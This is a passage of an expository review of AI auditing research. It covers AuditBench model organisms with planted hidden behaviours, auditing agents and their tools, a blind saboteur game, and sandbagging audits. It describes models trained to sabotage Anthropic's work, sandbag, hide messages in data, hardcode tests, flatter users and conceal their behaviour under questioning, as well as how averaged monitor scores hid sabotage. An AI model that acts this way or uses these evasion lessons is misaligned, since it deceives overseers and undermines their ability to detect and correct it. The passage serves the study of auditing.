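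Both kinds of model often admitted to their behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues put each through concealment training. They collected conversations in which an interrogator had extracted a confession, and had a language model rewrite the answers to remove it. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten conversations, and another with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples, using the original confessions as bad examples.

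Both versions also included 1,000 demonstrations of the planted behaviour, to stop the model from losing it. The finished document-trained models were therefore trained on demonstrations too, so their final behaviour can't be credited to the documents alone. Four of the behaviours, though, were measured before concealment training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) followed the document recipe in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* and had a language model score how strongly the trained models showed the behaviour. The average score was 75 out of 100, compared with 27 for the original Llama, so the documents had a large effect by themselves.

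### Checking strength and confessions

To measure how strongly each model showed its behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 scenarios designed to bring it out. A language model rated each response from 0 to 10, and they calculated the share rated at least 5. That share was higher for all 56 models than for the original Llama.

This check is necessary but not demanding. Almost the same pipeline produced the scenarios and the training transcripts, so for transcript-trained models the test closely resembles the training. The comparison also provides little information about behaviours that the original Llama already shows.

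For confessions, they used 50 new prompts and prefills. A prefill is text that the questioner places at the start of the model's reply, such as the beginning of a supposed private diary. A response counted as a confession if it mentioned the behaviour, but not if it merely displayed it. In a blog post in March, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues gave these rates:

| How the behaviour was planted | Before concealment training | After KTO |
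|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | about 9% | about 1% |
| Documents | about 51% | about 2% |

The team later retrained the KTO models, and these figures appear to predate the retraining. In the revised paper, KTO still reduces confessions more than supervised fine-tuning does.

Sheshadri and colleagues take the early confessions as further evidence that the planting worked. This evidence is fairly weak for document-trained models, because the documents stated outright that PRISM-4 has the behaviour, and a model could repeat that without ever acting on it. The 9% for transcript-trained models is more interesting, because they saw only demonstrations and still sometimes described the pattern.

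### What exactly is the ground truth?

AuditBench's answer key for each model is a sentence describing what the researchers tried to teach it. Unlike a simulated treatment effect, this description may be inaccurate, because the model may have learned a weaker or broader version of the intended behavior, or acquired other faults during training.

In the AuditBench behaviour called contextual optimism, the model is supposed to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. If the model praised Anthropic researchers in 90% of tests and everyone else in 85%, it would pass a test of behaviour strength, but the answer key would be wrong. An auditor who correctly reported that the model flatters everybody might then be marked wrong.

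In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) recommend checking a planted behaviour by measuring how often it appears with its trigger present, then again with only the trigger removed. They built medical models with planted biases, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, and tested them on pairs of cases that differed only in the trigger. A well-planted bias appears often with the trigger and rarely without it. AuditBench's strength check used only scenarios where the behaviour should appear, so it measured only the rate with the trigger present.

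A planted behaviour can also be shallow. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this for facts in *Believe It or Not*, using synthetic documents to teach Llama false claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). A model might repeat such a claim without otherwise relying on it, so they tested three aspects of what they call belief depth.

They tested generality by giving the model tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they either told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, or used a second model to argue against the claim over four turns. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to see whether the model represented the false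 claim in the same way as true ones.

Models trained on the documents used most of the planted claims in indirectly related tasks and usually defended them when challenged. A persuasive system prompt also changed the models' answers, but its effect often disappeared under pressure. Even after training on documents, models did not reliably stick to claims that contradicted basic knowledge. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A stricter probe, trained to separate planted falsehoods from truths, detected most planted claims but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues warn that detection doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim, since the probe may be picking up the unusual style of the documents.

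This is encouraging for AuditBench's document recipe, because a story about an invented chatbot doesn't contradict anything the model has already learned. However, Slocum and colleagues tested only facts, and say that values and other "normative beliefs" may behave differently. AuditBench also needs the model to promote itself, not just believe that PRISM-4 does, and a model could hold that belief firmly but follow it only loosely.

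Even a behaviour that passes every check can disappear during an audit. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that auditing methods that fine-tune the model further may erase the deception they are meant to expose. The auditor would then seem to have made the model honest.

### Faults that nobody planted

Unlike the 2017 causal competition, which had a mistake in its answer key, AuditBench had a mistake in its models. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanned behaviour and found that some models continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all from models trained with KTO.

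The cause was a bug in the KTO data. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the chatbot's answer should have been. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate on a targeted test fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. Before the fix, an auditor who reported this fault would have been correct but received no credit.

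Other side effects come from the training method itself. Nutter and colleagues found that training on documents makes models more likely to treat things that don't exist as real. They planted four AuditBench behaviours in the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3 and asked it about unrelated fictional names. The average probability it assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%.

Preferences also became less consistent. Nutter and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of items and estimated P, the probability of preferring one item to the other. They averaged |2P − 1|, which is 0 if the model chooses both items equally often and 1 if it always chooses the same one. For Llama, the average fell from 0.85 to 0.42, which is roughly equivalent to choosing its preferred item 71% of the time instead of 92%. This matters especially for planted objectives because it is hard to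 say that a model is pursuing a goal if its preferences keep changing.

A high behaviour rate can hide this kind of damage. Wang and colleagues describe two models that showed the same planted behaviour about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other kept repeating itself. The retrained AuditBench models seem less badly affected. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of them and found that their performance on instruction-following tests averaged 95.4% of the original Llama's, although the models sometimes made up facts or wandered off topic.

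People disagree about how much this matters. Arcadia Alignment's *your model organisms might be fried* (2026) reports damage in many published models, including an AuditBench model based on Qwen that used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. One of AuditBench's creators replied that the team had deliberately trained without reasoning and that the main results came from Llama. Another reader found most of the evidence for damage weak and thought the bigger problem for auditing tests was that the planted quirks were too conspicuous.

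There are ways to reduce the damage, but they can weaken the behaviour. Wang and colleagues average the weights of the planted model and the original:

W = (1 − q) W(original) + q W(planted).

With q = 1 this is the planted model, and lower values of q bring it closer to the original. Nutter and colleagues instead train the model on the documents before it is trained as a chatbot, then add the resulting change in weights to the finished chatbot. For Llama, this preserved much more of the model's preferences and its ability to tell what is real than the usual recipe did, but the behaviour score before concealment training was 43, compared with 75. After KTO, which includes demonstrations, the gap shrank to about 2 points.

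### Quirks and goals

Even if a model learned exactly what the researchers intended, they may have planted a quirk rather than a goal. A quirk is a fixed pattern, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on, whereas a goal is an outcome that the model would pursue by different means in different situations. AuditBench calls all 14 of its faults "behaviours", so dividing them into quirks and goals is a matter of judgement, but eight could plausibly be goals.

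| Behaviour | What the model does | Quirk or plausible goal | Resembles goal misgeneralization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to users | Agrees with users even when they are wrong | Goal | Yes |
| Hardcode test cases | Fakes solutions to impossible coding problems by writing in the expected answers | Goal | Yes |
| Emotional bond | Steers conversations so that users become attached to it | Goal | Partly |
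| Flattery | Always flatters the user | Quirk | Partly |
| Animal welfare | Withholds information from users who might harm animals | Goal | No |
| Secret loyalty | Subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions | Goal | No |
| Self-promotion | Summarizes information in ways that promote itself | Goal | No |
| Anti AI regulation | Expresses scepticism about specific AI laws | Goal | No |
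| Data poisoning | Hides messages about AI welfare in what it believes is synthetic data | Goal | No |
| Reward wireheading | Writes reward functions with exploitable flaws | Quirk | No |
| Contextual optimism | Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers | Quirk | No |
| Hallucinates citations | Invents sources on AI safety | Quirk | No |
| Defend objects | Becomes defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects | Quirk | No |
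| Increasing pep | Becomes much more cheerful as a conversation goes on | Quirk | No |

Deference to users is the closest match to the coin that always lay at the right-hand end. Suppose a developer rewards only accurate answers, but the users in training are nearly always right. Agreeing with them then earns the same reward as being accurate, except when a user makes a mistake. Similarly, if every training problem is solvable and has thorough tests, passing the tests is the same as solving the problem. If a problem is impossible, however, a model can only pass its tests without solving it.

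Flattery and emotional bonding are less clear examples of goal misgeneralization. Good help often leaves people pleased and inclined to return, so a model could come to pursue those reactions for their own sake. But if the developer rewards the model for user ratings, and users rate flattery highly, the reward itself is wrong and the behaviour is specification gaming. For most of the other behaviours, it is hard to think of an intended goal that the behaviour would match throughout training. A secret loyalty to Russia, for example, looks more like sabotage by someone with access to the training data.

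The goals in the table are plausible but unconfirmed, because the published checks don't test for them. One could test the emotional-bond model by telling it that users grow more attached to chatbots that give short answers. If its goal is user attachment, its answers should become shorter, whereas a fixed habit of warm conversation would leave them unchanged. The sycophancy replication used the same idea in its test with news articles, and its model barely passed.

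Whether a benchmark needs real goals depends on its purpose. *three types of model organism* (2026) counts AuditBench among the "worst-case" models, which should be at least as hard to deal with as the real problem but needn't work in the same way. It contrasts these with models that researchers build to be as similar as possible to the AI they are worried about, and with "natural" models, which show how faults emerge in realistic training. A well-hidden quirk may be enough for a worst-case test of auditing.

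Unlike the CoinRun agent, none of these models developed its fault through goal misgeneralization. AuditBench trained each behaviour in directly, and the sycophancy replication used the number of biases a response exploited as the training score.

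## How well do auditors find what was planted?

An AI agent that could only chat with AuditBench's models identified their planted behaviour in 35.5% of its audits. With the best extra tool, it succeeded in 58.0%. Both figures come from one fairly weak auditor, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues built the agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and told it to identify the planted behaviour. It could set system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. Once it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it had to submit ten guesses, and a language model checked whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent audited each of the 56 models 16 times in every configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits.

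This scoring is generous because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. Every model also had something to find, so the results don't measure false alarms. A developer who received ten suspicions about a real model would still have to work out which, if any, was right. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which reuses the investigator to look for narrow preferences such as a liking for owls or Fanta, counts an audit as successful only if the final report names the preference itself.

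### Which tools helped

Concealment training taught the models not to confess when questioned, so several of the black-box tools elicit text in other ways. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply; in user sampling, the model writes what a user might say; and in text completion, the model continues plain text outside any conversation. None of the three helped when the agent had to operate them itself.

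Sheshadri and colleagues then built "scaffolded" versions, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, the target model responds to all of them, and the agent receives the whole batch. These were the three best tools in the benchmark.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
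| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Scaffolded text completion leads because of its results on the document-trained models. On those models, it succeeded in 86.6% of audits when concealment was trained with supervised fine-tuning and 82.6% when it was trained with KTO. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on transcript-trained models. Because the tool makes a model continue plain text, it may simply recover some of the documents that the document-trained models were trained on. A developer can't assume that a real model was trained on documents describing its own fault.

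How the model was trained mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on document-trained models with supervised concealment training, but in 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. On this hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with KTO concealment training. The most useful tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity, and a form of steering that pushes the model towards the kind of answer it gives after a prefill. Sparse autoencoders added little overall.

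The concealment training had only taught the models to resist questioning, so one might have expected white-box tools to do better. One reader, commenting on Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, therefore called the results meaningful evidence against the usefulness of this kind of interpretability for auditing. Another agreed, but thought the results counted mainly against the current tools, since researchers have explored only a small part of what white-box methods could do.

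The tools' settings may also explain part of the pattern. Sheshadri and colleagues developed these settings on 12 of the 56 models, all of which had supervised concealment training. The KTO models are therefore a better test of how the tools work on new models, and the white-box tools lost their advantage on them.

The agent reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion just by chatting with the model, because these behaviours show up in ordinary conversation. It rarely found contextual optimism this way, because that behaviour appears only when the conversation suggests that the user is an Anthropic researcher. None of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, which prompts the model to write a user's messages, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model generated messages from users who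 said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared the model's responses to researchers from different companies.

In that case, the model supplied the situation that exposed it. This might not work for goal misgeneralization, because the revealing situation was missing from training. For example, a CoinRun agent that could describe its training levels would describe coins at the right-hand end.

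Auditors may also have missed some behaviours because they were planted too weakly. If a model barely shows its planted behaviour, there is little to find, but the benchmark still records a miss. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B, trained with the same combination of transcripts and KTO that made the Llama models hardest to audit. Only seven showed their behaviour clearly enough, compared with the original Qwen, to meet a standard set in advance. The Llama models passed their own strength check, so the same proportion may not apply to them.

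### Why useful evidence often failed to help

Running thousands of audits is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, they gave Haiku 4.5 a fixed batch of the tool's outputs and asked for ten guesses. In another, they told the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 the correct answer and asked whether each output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't improve the audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

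Part of the gap arose because the agent made poor use of its tools. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. With the unscaffolded tool, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed. When it could prefill the model's reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

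Other tools misled the agent. Petri expands short seed instructions into long conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and the agent could read summaries of the 50 most striking ones. With the summaries, the agent noticed in 41 of 64 audits that a model agreed with users who were wrong, compared with 17 by chat alone. But the number of audits in which it found concern for animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised.

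Petri's standard seeds mostly create opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, so its conversations were a poor guide to many of AuditBench's behaviours. Honesty steering did more harm, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

The last difficulty was to get from a clue to the right hypothesis, and sparse autoencoders provide an example of success and one of failure. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 audits by chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The tool showed internal features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. (This was one of the 12 models used to develop the tools, and activation oracles did better still, with 14 of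 16.)

The failure involved the model that fakes solutions to impossible programming problems. The sparse autoencoder again pointed to the right subject, with features such as the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked ordinary questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the behaviour.

The difference may depend on how much it helps an auditor to know the subject of the fault. Someone who suspects that a model is biased about AI regulation can ask about a few laws and read the answers. An agent that knows only that a model's fault involves programming has no particular reason to give it a problem with no solution, and the model behaves well on problems that have one. An auditor looking for goal misgeneralization faces the same difficulty.

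The agent also sometimes misread clear evidence. For the model that grows more cheerful during a conversation, Petri's summaries directly described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

Once an auditor has roughly the right suspicion, there are better ways to check it. Kane and colleagues fine-tune a model on examples of the suspected behaviour while allowing only a small, random share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has a related hidden behaviour should learn the examples more easily. For the model opposed to AI regulation, they used responses that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment of new systems. When 10–20% of the trainable weights could change, all seven AuditBench models learned more than the original Qwen did. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, but does need a suspicion and something to compare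 the model with. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

### Teams of agents and stronger agents

Before AuditBench, researchers tested automated auditors on the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit its grader. Three of the four human teams that investigated this model had uncovered its objective. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, inspect its internal activity and search its training data. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis.

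Anthropic then ran many of these investigators in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The improvement is large but smaller than it might have been. If each investigator had an independent 13% chance, then with only five of them the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 50%.

Unless Anthropic pooled very few investigators, either the investigators tended to fail in the same way or the outer agent didn't always recognize a correct answer.

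A second agent was given a description of a behaviour, then wrote and ran a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The agent failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. The 88% is not directly comparable with the 13%, because this agent was told what to look for. Both results fit the pattern in AuditBench, where checking a hypothesis was easier than thinking of it.

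Anthropic's third agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Anthropic also warns that it used the hidden-objective model both to develop the investigator and to test it, so the 13% and 42% results may not carry over to other models. The agents sometimes fail differently from people, for example by losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps them might not help a human auditor.

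Haiku 4.5 is now well behind the best models, and a stronger investigator might use AuditBench's tools better. Nobody seems to have published a full rerun of the benchmark with a stronger model, so it is unclear how much of the tool-to-agent gap would remain.

The closest evidence comes from a later attempt to audit the hidden-objective model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and gave it a new white-box tool made of two modified copies of the model under investigation. One copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the explanation alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the explanation has to carry information about what the model was computing,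 though it can still contain invented details.

To succeed, the auditor had to show that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the new tool succeeded in 12–15% of attempts without seeing any training data. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read an explanation that linked this to known biases in reward models.

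These figures are not comparable with the 13% from 2025 because the auditing model, its software and the grading rules had all changed, and the earlier agents had relied on access to training data. But the low score without the new tool shows that a more capable auditor was not enough by itself.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that auditing agents did better when they could search only the documents from the first stage of training than when they could search everything. The agents seemed to assume that faults come from the later stages, so they looked there first. Without the later data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional Oxford study almost immediately.

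In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama, then trained one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. They attached the adapter to the AuditBench models, which weren't used in its training. The standard investigator succeeded in 59% of audits with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. However, scaffolded text completion reached 58.0% on AuditBench's corrected models, so it isn't clear that the adapter is still ahead.

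The adapter described the planted behaviour correctly at least some of the time on 50 of the 56 models. But it raises many false alarms, because it tends to attribute behaviours from its own training to models that don't have them. A scoring rule that accepts any of ten guesses leaves many of these false alarms uncounted.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the Llama replication of the hidden-objective model. Across 100 questions, the model admitted to 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and two without it. It never said it was trying to get high reward-model scores. An auditor could correctly list many biases this way and still not identify the objective behind them, if the replication had learned one.

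### A blind test with three saboteurs

An auditor checking a model before release doesn't know whether there is anything to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation by mixing faulty models with benign ones. They tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic performs on new models.

All five models came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with internal knowledge of Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues made three saboteurs by transcript distillation, training them on transcripts from a model secretly told to sabotage Anthropic's work. For one saboteur, that model was told to do as much damage as possible. For the other two, it was told to be subtle, and one of these was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically. None of the saboteurs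 received concealment training. The clean controls were the starting model and a copy trained on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

Petri then generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. It summarized and scored each transcript, and produced average scores and an overall report for each model. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the results without knowing which models were which. He classified all five models correctly. He gave each saboteur a more than 97% chance of trying to sabotage Anthropic, and each benign model a less than 50% chance.

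The automated results alone would have exposed only the most destructive saboteur. The overall reports didn't identify the two subtler ones as saboteurs, and on average those two scored no worse than the benign models.

Yet the individual transcripts contained the evidence. In one, a subtler saboteur wrote in its private reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". Petri had almost always flagged such conversations correctly, but it lost that information when it combined thousands of them.

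A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that transcripts receive scores from 1 to 10, that an ordinary one gets 2, and that ten of 2,100 contain blatant sabotage and get 10. The average is then

(2,090 × 2 + 10 × 10) / 2,100 ≈ 2.04.

Ten incriminating conversations moved the score by 0.04, and a few more cases of ordinary bad behaviour in another model would hide the difference. Bowman instead read the transcripts with the highest scores. The score for bizarre behaviour was especially useful for finding incriminating examples, though nobody had designed it to measure sabotage.

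The comparison was also difficult because both benign models showed more misaligned behaviour than the released version of Sonnet 4.5. In the most serious case, the starting model gave a clearly false and misleading report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. Bowman could not find further clear examples of sabotage, but this incident is one reason he did not rule sabotage out.

All five models in the game scored worse than the released Sonnet 4.5, so an auditor who used it as the only baseline might have accused every one of them. Some of the bad behaviour also appeared in the benign models, so it had nothing to do with the sabotage training. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the benign models had behaved as well as Sonnet 4.5, the automated scores would have been enough to identify the sabotaged ones, which would have made the game misleadingly easy.

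Bowman found clear examples of blatant sabotage from both of the subtler saboteurs, even though they committed it less than 1% of the time on coding tasks from ordinary Claude Code users. But other traits made them easier to catch. They sometimes sabotaged work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice, and they had not learned to hide their intentions.

Treutlein and colleagues expect auditors to have much more trouble with a model that does only slightly worse work than it could, because each failure would look like an honest mistake. An auditor would have to compare average performance across many tasks, and the researchers had not seen their automated agents do this effectively.

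*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) had already tested auditors on a fault of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained two models to sandbag, or conceal their true abilities, on certain tests. They mixed these with three benign models that had suspicious habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, a team of human auditors had classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three benign models. In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models and classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

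Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues say they tested too few models to estimate detection rates. When Shenoy and colleagues later applied an introspection adapter to the two sandbaggers, 33.0% of responses described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The adapter did not identify which abilities the sandbaggers were hiding.

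## Are planted objectives easier to find than ones that arise in training?

A detection rate measured on models with planted faults applies to ordinary models only if planted faults are about as easy to find as those that arise in ordinary training. Training a finished model on thousands of texts about one subject may make a planted fault easier to find by leaving traces that reveal the subject. Training the model to conceal the fault may make it harder to find, by hiding it better than anything in ordinary training does.

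There is good evidence for such marks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the subject of a model's fine-tuning is often detectable in its internal activity, even when the model is processing something unrelated.

### How fine-tuning leaves readable traces

At each layer, a language model turns every token of a text into a long list of numbers, its activations. Minder and colleagues gave 10,000 passages of ordinary web text to a fine-tuned model and to the same model before fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they took the activations h at the middle layer and subtracted:

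δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original).

They then averaged δ over all the passages. Because the passages covered many topics, the average is mainly what fine-tuning adds to the activations regardless of the text.

The researchers translated this difference, a list of numbers, into words in two ways. The first, Patchscope, takes a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, puts the difference in place of that word, and records which words the model then considers likely. The second, steering, adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it answers 20 everyday requests. The researchers used the largest multiple that still gave coherent answers.

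One model had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

The 33 model organisms tested had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave bad advice on subjects such as medicine or finance, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the model with a preference for cats. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words from Patchscope were related to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of organism and the underlying model.

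To see whether this helps an audit, Minder and colleagues asked an agent built on GPT-5 to describe what each model had learned. Another model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

| What the agent could use | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results and 5 prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 prompts to the models, no activation results | 39% | 1% |

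A grade of 2 is easy to earn. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent earned it by naming the topic. The 91% therefore mostly measures whether the agent found the right subject, which was not enough to expose the AuditBench model that cheats at programming. Still, an agent that never prompted the model did far better than one that sent it 50 prompts.

Ordinary training doesn't seem to leave such marks. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces of the broad fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, and weaker traces after training on a moderately narrow field. They also compared some of their fine-tuned chatbots with the raw models from before chat training. That difference includes everything the model learned in becoming a chatbot, yet the agent identified the false facts about as well as before, because the short, narrow training had left stronger traces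 than the much broader chat training.

Their explanation is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by always leaning towards cakes. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's. For example, in two dimensions with δ along the first axis, if the fine-tuned model's activations are (5, 2) and the original model's are (1, 3), the altered activations are (1, 2). The three altered models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, as expected. Two also became better at predicting ordinary text. The third became slightly worse, but no more than after a comparable replacement along an unrelated direction.

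If overfitting is the cause, some natural faults might leave traces too, because a proxy objective also depends on something that stays the same throughout training, such as the position of a coin. But a developer's training data cover many tasks, and the regularity may hold in only one of them. None of the 33 organisms covers this case.

### One quirk, seven recipes

Mixing ordinary text into the training data can weaken these traces. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added web text. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and when the amounts were equal, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2. However, the smallest Llama model, which lost its traces fastest, also learned the false facts less well. Some of the improvement in realism may therefore have come from the planted fault being weaker.

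In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the strength of the fault constant. They gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever military matters came up. For each quirk, they adjusted the training until the different versions showed it about equally often, mostly within six percentage points of a reference version.

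Six of the seven recipes used by Szablewski and colleagues start from a finished model and use transcripts, synthetic documents or preference training with DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh needs a model with published training data, such as OLMo 2. They repeated that model's original DPO stage with some of the examples altered to favour the quirk. The model then learned the quirk alongside everything else in that stage, much as it might pick up a fault from flawed data. Like fitting a generative model to a real causal dataset, this approach keeps as much of the real material as it can.

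They tested four white-box tools on 61 of these model organisms. For nearly every quirk, on both OLMo and Google's Gemma, the integrated recipe produced the lowest or second-lowest scores with activation oracles and steering. It did not always produce the lowest scores with the logit lens, which converts activations directly into likely words.

A method that takes fewer resources made quirks at least as hard to read. Szablewski and colleagues had a model organism answer prompts, then trained a clean model from a different family on those answers. The table shows the share of attempts in which an investigator with an activation oracle identified the quirk.

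| How the model got its quirk | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated recipe | 10.8% |
| Learning from another organism's answers, average | 16.3% |
| Learning from the answers of an organism that had DPO after its normal training | 6.0% |

One possible reason is that the second model is trained on another chatbot's ordinary answers, which contain the quirk, rather than on the stilted documents or transcripts that planted it. But a low score doesn't make a model realistic, since few natural faults arise by copying a model that someone has tampered with.

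Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In two of eight comparisons on OLMo, activation oracles did substantially worse after the mixing. In two they did substantially better, and in four about the same. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' result. Holding the quirk's strength constant may explain part of the difference. But the two teams also used different data, and much of Szablewski and colleagues' unrelated chat data was duplicates.

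Other details of the recipe also mattered. The submarine quirk was harder to read when a language model wrote the training examples than when the researchers drew them from existing data. Switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which recipe was easiest to audit. Shuffling the order of the examples made little difference, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gaps between recipes.

A tool's success rate therefore also depends on the fault and the recipe used to plant it, and changing the recipe can matter more than changing the tool. These experiments used harmless quirks in models of about 1 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that developers worry about. But results on AuditBench's much larger models depend in a similar way on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour.

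Szablewski and colleagues expect faults from earlier stages of training to be even harder to detect. Testing this properly takes a lot of compute because researchers have to repeat all the later stages. Nutter and colleagues did so once, to check a shortcut. They had trained the raw model on documents and added the change in weights to the finished chatbot. On several tests of coherence, the shortcut gave results closer to those of the full process than training the finished chatbot directly did. These tests measured side effects, though, and a model with fewer side effects isn't necessarily harder to audit.

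### Measuring how natural a model looks

If the training method matters this much, it would help to know which planted models resemble ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues measure this resemblance by comparing each planted model with the model it came from.

Their measure for activations follows the method of Minder and colleagues. They compute the average activation difference on unrelated text, translate it into 20 words at each of the first five positions, and have a language model judge which words relate to the planted behaviour. For a perfectly natural organism, none of the words would relate to that behaviour.

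To test written reasoning, the researchers give both models school mathematics problems and keep only those that both solve correctly, so that the answers can't reveal which model is the organism. A judge sees a few labelled examples and then tries to identify which model wrote each new solution. If the judge is right no more than 50% of the time, the organism's reasoning looks natural. An organism could pass this test and still reason oddly about subjects other than mathematics.

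Wang and colleagues applied these measures to 80 published organisms that follow a hidden rule, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car. They rescaled the scores so that an organism indistinguishable from the original model would score 1. The organisms scored 0.47 for their reasoning and 0.86 for their general chat quality. Retraining them on the same rules with DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning significantly improved both scores.

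They then treat planting as a problem with several objectives. The aim is to find a model M that will

maximize R(M), subject to Vₖ(M) ≥ bₖ for every k.

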